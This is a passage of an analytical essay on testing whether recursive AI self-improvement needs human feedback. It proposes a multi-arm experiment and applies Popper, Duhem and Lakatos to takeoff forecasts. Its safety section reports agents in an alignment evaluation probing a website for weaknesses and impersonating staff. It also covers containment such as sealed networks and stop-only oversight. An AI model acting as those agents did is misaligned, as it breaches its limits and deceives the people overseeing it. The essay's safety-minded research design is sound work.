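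Longer chains exist on a small scale. In *ToolACE-DEV* (2025), a model with 8 billion parameters trained itself to use software tools over three rounds, and each round helped less than the one before. The suggested explanation is that a model learns little from its own examples once it is confident about them.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) follows an even smaller model through thirteen rounds in which its tools and instructions changed but its weights stayed fixed. Its score rose from 0.156 to 0.204, 0.221 and 0.225, and then the next two rounds produced nothing worth keeping. Anyone who had stopped there would have concluded that the model could improve no further, but a later version scored 0.305. When the experimenters then changed how much text the model could take in at once, the same version scored 0.269, a drop larger than most of the early gains.

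*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a loop in which each trained model is the starting point for the next. If progress stalls, the model may have no more to gain, or the tests may no longer reveal what it still gets wrong. In the second case, changing the tests may restart progress without help from people.

### The missing experiment

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a 2025 essay in which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that the debate about explosive software progress relies on shaky data and that experiments are the best way to improve it. To test whether AI still needs human feedback, an experiment would need several generations and at least three arms (groups that receive different treatments).

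All the arms would begin with the same model, code and stored data. In each generation, the current model would do research and train a successor, which would then take over the research. One arm would receive no new human feedback. A second would receive perhaps ten hours of advice per generation, and a third would receive as much feedback as an ordinary laboratory provides. Other arms could receive only one kind of feedback, such as judgements without ideas.

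Every arm would get the same computing power for experiments, training and running the agents. METR (2026) notes that measuring how much of a laboratory's progress comes from AI normally requires separate estimates of what human work and training compute contributed. Giving each arm the same compute makes this much easier, because only the feedback differs. The arms also need the same deadline for each generation, since autonomy means no loss of pace. If human reviews take three days, those days should count against the time allowed for the arm with people.

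Agents in the arm without feedback would have to work without the live internet. Researchers publish new AI papers every day, and an agent that read them would receive new human ideas. The agents could instead use a copy of the web saved on the first day of the experiment.

Outside evaluators would test every generation without knowing which arm a model came from. They would keep the results secret until the end so that their judgements didn't become human feedback. They should write new tests for each generation and examine one model per arm, which the arm would choose before testing, because picking the best of 150 by test score rewards luck. The agents could still use any automatic checks that existed at the start or that they wrote themselves.

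The table gives invented gains in ECI points for four successive generations. Computing power and hours of human feedback stay constant across generations, so gains that keep growing indicate self-sustaining acceleration.

| Hypothesis | Full feedback | Limited feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, accelerating | 4, 4.8, 5.8, 6.9 | 4, 4.8, 5.8, 6.9 | 4, 4.8, 5.8, 6.9 |
| Autonomous, not accelerating | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
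| Human-coupled, accelerating | 4, 4.8, 5.8, 6.9 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 |
| Human-coupled, not accelerating | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 3, 2.3, 1.7 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 |

The first generation gains 4 points under every hypothesis, because a model can benefit from earlier human guidance for a while. An experiment that stopped there could not distinguish them. Their predictions start to differ in the second generation, but luck could easily hide the difference.

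If luck typically raises or lowers each generation's gain by 1.5 points, it will typically create a gap of about 3 points between two arms' totals after two generations. In the last row, full feedback would be only 2 points ahead of no feedback by then. After four generations it would be 8.5 points ahead, and the typical gap from luck would be about 4.2 points. Running three copies of each arm and averaging them would reduce the typical gap from luck to about 2.4 points.

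A weak dependence on people would be much harder to detect. If each generation without human feedback gained 10 per cent less than the one before, that arm would be only 2.2 points behind after four generations. The experimenters would therefore have to state beforehand how small a loss they would count as zero.

After the fourth generation, people could rejoin the arm that had run without them. If its gains recovered, that would confirm that a lack of human feedback had slowed it, especially if restoring one kind of feedback was enough. If all the arms had slowed equally, the cause would be something else, such as a shortage of computing power or easy ideas.

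### Cost and smaller versions

OpenRSI, a project building large tests for AI research agents, puts one run of its main post-training task at 20,864 hours on an H100, a common AI chip. An experiment with three arms, three copies of each arm and four generations per copy would take 36 runs. At 20,000 chip-hours each and an assumed $2.50 an hour, they would cost $1.8 million. People could cost more than chips. Five researchers working full time for eight weeks per generation, at $150 an hour, would add $2.9 million across the three copies of the full-feedback arm alone. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a large laboratory could easily afford the experiment. It would cost far more at frontier scale, where each generation is a new flagship model.

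Experiments cost much less in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Prime Intellect uses a version with a 124-million-parameter model, in which agents start from a method that needs 3,290 training steps and try to reduce that number. The latest claimed record is 2,600 steps. Results depend heavily on the starting point. METR started its agents from a version that people had already improved dozens of times, and The Decoder reports that the best two models made it only about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster. Apparent gains by two older models were noise.

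The speedrun can test whether agents find improvements without help, but not whether improvement is recursive, because a 124-million-parameter model cannot do AI research. In a small recursive test, the agents could improve their own tools and instructions and use the improved version in the next round. Or they could train a model just large enough to act as a researcher. For that purpose, OpenRSI's post-training task, which uses a model of 122 billion parameters, looks more promising than its pretraining task, whose models have at most about 2.5 billion. Experimenters can also repeat small experiments often enough to average out luck. Shi and colleagues could not do that at 30 billion parameters, where every repeat was another full training run. They also ran their system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results at those sizes for comparison.

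### Running it safely

The arm without human feedback would be the most informative and the most dangerous. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI tries to deceive anyone. Over several generations, each model could train the next to have the same error, while every score the agents could see kept rising.

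The agents may also look for help outside the experiment. In October 2026, agents in an outside company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, though Epoch says they reached no private data. A multi-generation test would need a sealed network, a limit on model size and a final generation set in advance.

People could watch for danger without giving feedback about the research if they were allowed to stop an arm of the experiment but not to tell the AI why or suggest a repair. A stopped arm should not count as evidence that improvement needs people, because it might have kept improving if left running. If safety officers stopped only the arms that were improving fastest, leaving those arms out of the results would make autonomous improvement look slower than it was. The experimenters would therefore have to publish each stopped arm's results up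 to that point and the reason for stopping it.

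## Whether a model that survives every observation tells us anything

Suppose a laboratory ran an experiment over several generations of models, and the models without human feedback fell behind. Someone who expects AI to improve without human feedback could reply that next year's models will not need it. If those models had kept up, someone who expects people to remain essential could reply that the laboratory had chosen unusually easy research. Either reply might be correct, but no result can change the mind of someone who answers every contrary result this way.

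### Two camps with an answer to everything

This problem arose at CSET's July 2025 workshop, which brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. Toner and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to use evidence to decide between the camps in advance, because each could use its assumptions to explain any contrary result as a temporary departure from the course it expected.

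At the time, for example, the best models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. The slow camp could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while the fast camp could blame the software that connected the models to the computer and expect performance to jump once engineers improved it.

The slow camp has an equally good answer when AI does well. The fast camp expects that as AI takes over more research tasks, the rest will be automated faster. The slow camp can reply that those tasks were the easy ones, which people can describe precisely and check with little effort, so AI will only reach the next obstacle sooner.

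Another reply, this one about human feedback, is that people will always be needed somewhere. This is the "expanding pie" again, and it may be true, but no list of automated tasks could contradict it, because "somewhere" can always mean a task that isn't on the list. The forecast that AI will *eventually* do without people has the same weakness, because it sets no date.

The workshop's participants often talked past one another because they had different pictures of automation. In one, AI makes research 20 per cent more productive at first, then ten, a hundred and a thousand times more productive. In another, AI automates just as much, but the extra research yields too little to keep the process going. In a third, a few tasks resist automation and hold back everything else. All three begin in much the same way, with AI taking over some tasks and research speeding up a little. Evidence from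 that early stage therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between any two of them, however much anyone collects.

### What Popper asked of a theory

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalled a similar experience in Vienna in 1919. He told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

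Popper suspected that the earlier thousand cases were no sounder than this one, because Adler had interpreted each of them with his theory and then counted it as support. Popper gave the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men feel inferior. The first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. Because the theory can explain both men equally well, neither case supports it.

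Einstein's theory of gravity impressed Popper because it could have failed. It implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars near the sun should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Finding no shift in 1919 would have shown that the theory was wrong. Popper added in a footnote that older physics could account for about half of the shift if light consisted of particles. The size of the shift therefore mattered as well as its existence.

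Popper concluded that a good theory rules things out, and that "the more a theory forbids, the better it is". Confirmations count only if they come from predictions that might well have failed. Astrologers avoid that risk by predicting things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly go wrong, which he called a soothsayer's trick.

Popper considered the theories of Freud and Adler untestable, but he believed that much of what they wrote was important and might one day belong to a testable science. He denied that their cases had confirmed it. Similarly, a takeoff model that rules nothing out may describe the future correctly, but we have no reason to believe it just because nothing has contradicted it.

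### Finding the faulty assumption

Popper's rule is hard to apply because a theory rarely yields a prediction by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave an example from optics in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. Newton thought that light consisted of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured both speeds in the nineteenth century and found that light is slower in water. This showed that Newton had made a mistake, but not where. The projectiles might not exist, or Newton might have been wrong about how water acts on them. Duhem thought that physicists who valued the projectiles enough could have built a theory around them that agreed with Foucault's result.

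He compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to guess the cause of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a broken watch apart and examine each wheel until he finds the faulty one.

Suppose a takeoff model predicts that a laboratory's progress will accelerate during 2027, but it doesn't. The model may be wrong, but it's also possible that the benchmarks missed the acceleration, chips ran short, or the laboratory used its best AI system to serve customers instead of for research. The multi-arm experiment described earlier is closer to the watchmaker's method, since a chip shortage would affect every arm alike.

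The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we change our other beliefs drastically enough. In an extreme case, we can dismiss a contrary observation as a hallucination.

Quine's claim is about what logic permits, which includes much that no sensible person would do. He observed that people prefer to disturb their beliefs as little as possible and to keep them simple. According to the editors who reprinted Duhem's chapter, the philosopher Larry Laudan complained that arguments of this kind are either true but harmless or dramatic but false. A forecaster can always blame the benchmarks, but it doesn't follow that doing so is as reasonable as giving up the forecast.

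The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two difficulties. After a prediction fails, one may not know which assumption to give up. Even before any prediction has failed, several theories may fit the same evidence equally well. Forecasters of AI face both difficulties. For the first, it helps to have settled the other assumptions before testing the prediction. For the second, one has to look for a situation in which the theories predict different outcomes.

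Duhem offered no rule for deciding which assumption to give up. The philosopher Milena Ivanova explains that he expected scientists to fall back on intuition.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers twice tried to save Newton's law of gravity by assuming an unseen planet, and it worked only the first time. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as the law predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course and calculated where that planet had to be. He wrote to Johann Galle in Berlin, who found Neptune the night the letter arrived, within one degree of the predicted position.

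Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's law either. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed something unseen, this time a planet or a group of asteroids close to the sun. After an amateur astronomer reported seeing an object cross the sun's disc, Le Verrier announced the discovery of a planet, which he named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades and reported several sightings, but confirmed none. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity and no extra planet.

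In *Underdetermination at the frontier*, the Substack writer elsiejang1 applies this story to the CSET workshop. Le Verrier could not have known in advance that he should keep Newton's law for Uranus and abandon it for Mercury. Each camp at the workshop likewise protects a central belief by adjusting others, as scientists have always done.

The comparison is fair, but it makes both camps' claims look more testable than they are. Le Verrier told astronomers where to point their telescopes, so they could check his proposal. The claim that a bottleneck is temporary can be checked in the same way only if it includes a date by which the bottleneck should be gone.

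In *Science and Pseudoscience*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1973) based a rule on this difference. He thought Popper had ignored how stubborn good scientists are. Everyone knew that Newton's theory could not properly explain the moon's motion when he published it, and a distinguished physicist refuted Einstein's relativity in the year it appeared, but both theories survived. In Lakatos's account, scientists work within research programmes. Each programme has a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of further assumptions that scientists change when predictions fail.

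Lakatos considered such changes productive if they led to new, unexpected facts. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and it did so after both men had died. In Lakatos's view, a programme degenerates if its supporters only invent explanations for facts they already know. His example was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that workers would grow poorer and that revolution would come first to the most industrial countries. When neither happened, they found an explanation for each failure but, he claimed, never successfully predicted anything surprising.

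By this rule, the planet Vulcan was a respectable proposal because anyone with a telescope could look for it. That would have changed if its supporters had responded to each failed search by claiming the planet was a little smaller.

Lakatos was patient with young research programmes, which may need decades to produce results. AI takeoff modelling is a young field, so one failed forecast is a poor reason to abandon a model. But Lakatos also thought that people who stick with a failing programme and try to improve it must, to be honest, keep its record public.

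### Three ways to survive

Observations may have failed to contradict a takeoff model for very different reasons. One is that the model passed a risky test. Clark's forecast will have passed such a test if an AI system trains its successor unaided by the end of 2028, because many informed people expect that not to happen by then.

A model may also survive every observation because it has made no predictions. Burtsev's scenarios are an example, since he does not offer them as forecasts. Whether ASI takes longer than in his fastest scenario should therefore count neither for nor against him.

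The third way is to refit the model after each result. Suppose a modeller has three yearly capability scores of 140, 150 and 165, and fits a curve with three adjustable numbers (a starting score, a first gain and a yearly change in the gain). The curve passes exactly through all three scores, but a curve of this kind can be fitted to any three scores. Since the gain rose from 10 points to 15, the curve predicts a gain of 20 in the next year, to 185, but the actual score is 176. The modeller adds a fourth number for a bottleneck that sets in after the third year, and the model again fits every score, even though its only prediction was wrong.

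Refitting a model to new data is legitimate, and better than ignoring the data. The AI Futures Project was right to revise its median dates when its evidence changed. But a model's fit to the data used to adjust it does not count as a successful prediction, so its next test is the first result not used in the refitting.

It isn't always obvious that a number is adjustable. In Burtsev's model, self-amplification has to end as capability nears the limit of current methods. He adds that a new architecture or scientific advance could raise that limit, which might prolong or restart the amplification. That is plausible, and engineers might be able to recognise such an advance independently. But if modellers infer a higher limit from the continued amplification itself, no amount of amplification could contradict the model.

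Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit shows that an old fact can still be good evidence. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in the orbit for decades, so he was not predicting anything new. But his equations contained no number he could have adjusted to suit Mercury, so if they had given the wrong orbit, he would have had no easy way to repair them.

### What vagueness costs

We can use probability to calculate how much a model loses by being vague. For example, two models might predict how long METR's time horizon takes to double. The precise model spreads its probability evenly from 3.5 to 4.5 months, while the vague one spreads it evenly from 1 to 24 months.

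The precise model puts all its probability into a range one month wide. The vague model has to cover 23 months, so each month gets 1/23 of its probability, or about 4 per cent. If the doubling time turns out to be 4 months, the likelihood ratio is

1 / (1/23) = 23

in favour of the precise model. Someone who had thought the two models equally likely should now give the precise one a 96 per cent chance of being the better of the two. The vague model did allow for 4 months, as its author will no doubt point out, but it allowed for 3 and 20 months just as readily.

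If the doubling time turns out to be 7 months, the precise model is refuted, because it assigned that result zero probability. The vague model survives, but it is no more accurate than before, and it would do worse than a third model that had predicted between 6.5 and 7.5 months.

A sensible forecaster would not rule out 7 months. Suppose the precise model keeps 90 per cent of its probability between 3.5 and 4.5 months and spreads the other 10 per cent evenly from 1 to 24. Its advantage at 4 months falls only from 23 to about 21, while the odds against it at 7 months become 10 to 1 instead of infinite.

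When measurements are poor, a correct prediction gives less reason to favour a precise model over a vague one. If METR could establish only that the doubling time was between 3 and 6 months, the original precise model would have given that result a 100 per cent chance and the vague model would have given it 3/23, or 13 per cent, a ratio of 7.7.

The size of the penalty over several years depends on what the vague modeller means. If they think there is one steady doubling time but don't know what it is, then after a clear reading of 4 months they will expect 4 months next year as well, and the penalty applies only once. If they think each year could bring anything from 1 to 24 months, it applies every year. In that case, if the precise modeller predicts 3.5 to 4.5 months for each of two years and both readings are 4, the ratio is 23 × 23, or 529 to 1. The penalty also applies every year to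 a modeller who refits everything after each result but never narrows the next prediction.

Popper would probably not have welcomed this calculation. According to Lakatos, he argued that every theory has a mathematical probability of zero whatever the evidence. But calculating a likelihood ratio doesn't require the probability of either theory. It compares the probability each theory gave to what happened, and it favors theories that rule out more when their predictions hold, as Popper wanted.

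### The defence of untested models

Supporters of models like Burtsev's can fairly object that the models were never meant to predict. A mortgage calculator shows that a loan of £200,000 over 25 years costs £1,056 a month at an interest rate of 4 per cent and £1,289 at 6 per cent. It doesn't predict the interest rate, and no future rate could prove it wrong, but it is still very useful to a family deciding whether to buy a house.

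Takeoff models can be useful in the same way. A single consistent model in which progress accelerates while still depending on people is enough to refute the claim that this is impossible, even without data. Such models also show which unknown matters most, and therefore what to measure. Burtsev, for example, wants researchers to measure the feedback directly instead of judging it by the slope of a benchmark curve.

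The comparison with a mortgage has limits, however, because banks do calculate interest with the calculator's formula, whereas nobody knows whether research follows the equations of any takeoff model. In Tadepalli's model, a small permanent need for people puts a ceiling on research, and that ceiling can change a hundredfold depending on how well AI work makes up for scarce human work. A conclusion that depends on assumptions is useful only to someone who knows how much it changes when the assumptions change slightly.

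The other defence is that decisive evidence may come too late. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems are used outside them. elsiejang1 points out that astronomers could wait decades to learn whether Vulcan existed, whereas governments may have no time to prepare once the evidence about AI is clear.

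Burtsev's equations show that recursive self-improvement could begin unnoticed. Suppose that, without feedback from AI, the growing difficulty of research would erode the benefit of an early improvement at a rate of 50 per cent a year. With a reproduction number of 1.06 and a half-year delay, the benefit instead grows by about 2.4 per cent a year and takes 29 years to double. With a reproduction number of 0.94, it shrinks by about 2.4 per cent a year. Only the first loop amplifies itself, but a few years of benchmark scores wouldn't be enough to tell the two apart. If the first loop then became stronger, its acceleration might soon be obvious, but only years after it had crossed the threshold.

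This is a good argument for acting before there is proof. If a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 1 per cent. Participants at the workshop disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but they broadly agreed that it was possible and justified preparing now. Toner and colleagues count stronger cyber defences and emergency plans for a sudden jump in AI capabilities among the measures that governments would be unlikely to regret.

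This argument for precaution gives us no reason to believe the model. We cannot use an untested model to judge whether the chance is above 1 per cent, so we need other evidence, such as measurements of what AI can already do in research. Without that evidence, the same argument would justify precautions against any frightening story whose proof would arrive too late. More drastic precautions need stronger evidence. A dramatic curve might be reason enough to write an emergency plan, but it would be a very weak reason to halt AI research worldwide.

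A model that has survived only because it predicts nothing can still help people plan for several futures and decide what to measure, but it is no basis for forecasting a date or a probability. Ten years without a contradiction make it no more credible than one year does, because no observation could have contradicted it.

### Keeping forecasters to their word

The simplest remedy is to register predictions in advance. A forecaster would publish the quantity, the date and the other details from the five-step procedure described earlier, with probabilities for the whole range of results. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, most of the collaborators wrongly predicted that technical faults would stop the AI agents. Because those predictions are on record, the collaborators who made them cannot claim to have expected competent engineering all along.

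Forecasters should register every prediction they make. Otherwise, someone could publish 23 models that each cover a different month between 1 and 24, and one of them would be bound to beat the vague model by 23 to 1. Readers who saw only that one would be impressed, even though its author knew no more than the person who built the vague model.

Forecasters also need to keep a revision log. For each change to a model, it would give the date, the result that prompted the change, what the old version predicted, and any new predictions the revised version makes. The last entry applies Lakatos's rule, because a change that leads to no new prediction has only protected the model. Readers could then score every version on its own forecasts. Without a log, a forecaster who postpones a predicted date by a year every year may look accurate, because the date in the current version has not yet arrived.

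Registration works best if each side first restates its favourite reply as a prediction that could prove wrong. The numbers and dates in the table are only illustrations.

| Reply | Why nothing can contradict it | A version that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| That bottleneck is temporary | It has no date | By the end of 2027, AI will plan experiments as well as the laboratory's own staff |
| Those tasks were the easy ones | People decide which tasks were easy after AI has done them | Of 50 research tasks that both sides list as hard today, AI will do fewer than 10 unaided by the end of 2027 |
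| People will always be needed somewhere | It names no task | If people stop choosing experiments for three generations, progress will slow by at least a fifth |
| AI will eventually do without people | It has no date | By the end of 2029, a loop will run for three generations without new human feedback and lose no pace |

The most demanding remedy is for opponents to agree on a test before anyone runs it. Toner and colleagues cite *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology* as examples of the fast and slow views. After the workshop, writers from both teams published a joint article on what they agreed about. Agreeing on a test would be harder, because each side would have to give up excuses in advance. For example, both sides could inspect the software that connects a model to its computer and certify that it works. If the model then failed, the fast camp could no longer blame the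 software.

They would also need suitable data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that most existing data come from benchmarks, which may not reflect how far AI has automated research in practice. It proposes fourteen metrics that opponents could choose from. Toner and colleagues add that companies may release information selectively, for instance to attract investors. A laboratory that takes part should therefore promise, before it knows the result, to publish it.

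Finally, each side should write down how probable it considers each outcome. Suppose the fast camp gives an AI system a 70 per cent chance of passing and the slow camp gives it 20 per cent. A pass would favour the fast camp by 3.5 to 1, and a failure would favour the slow camp by about 2.7 to 1. If both camps write down 50 per cent, neither result would favour either camp, so they should look for a different test rather than pay for this one.
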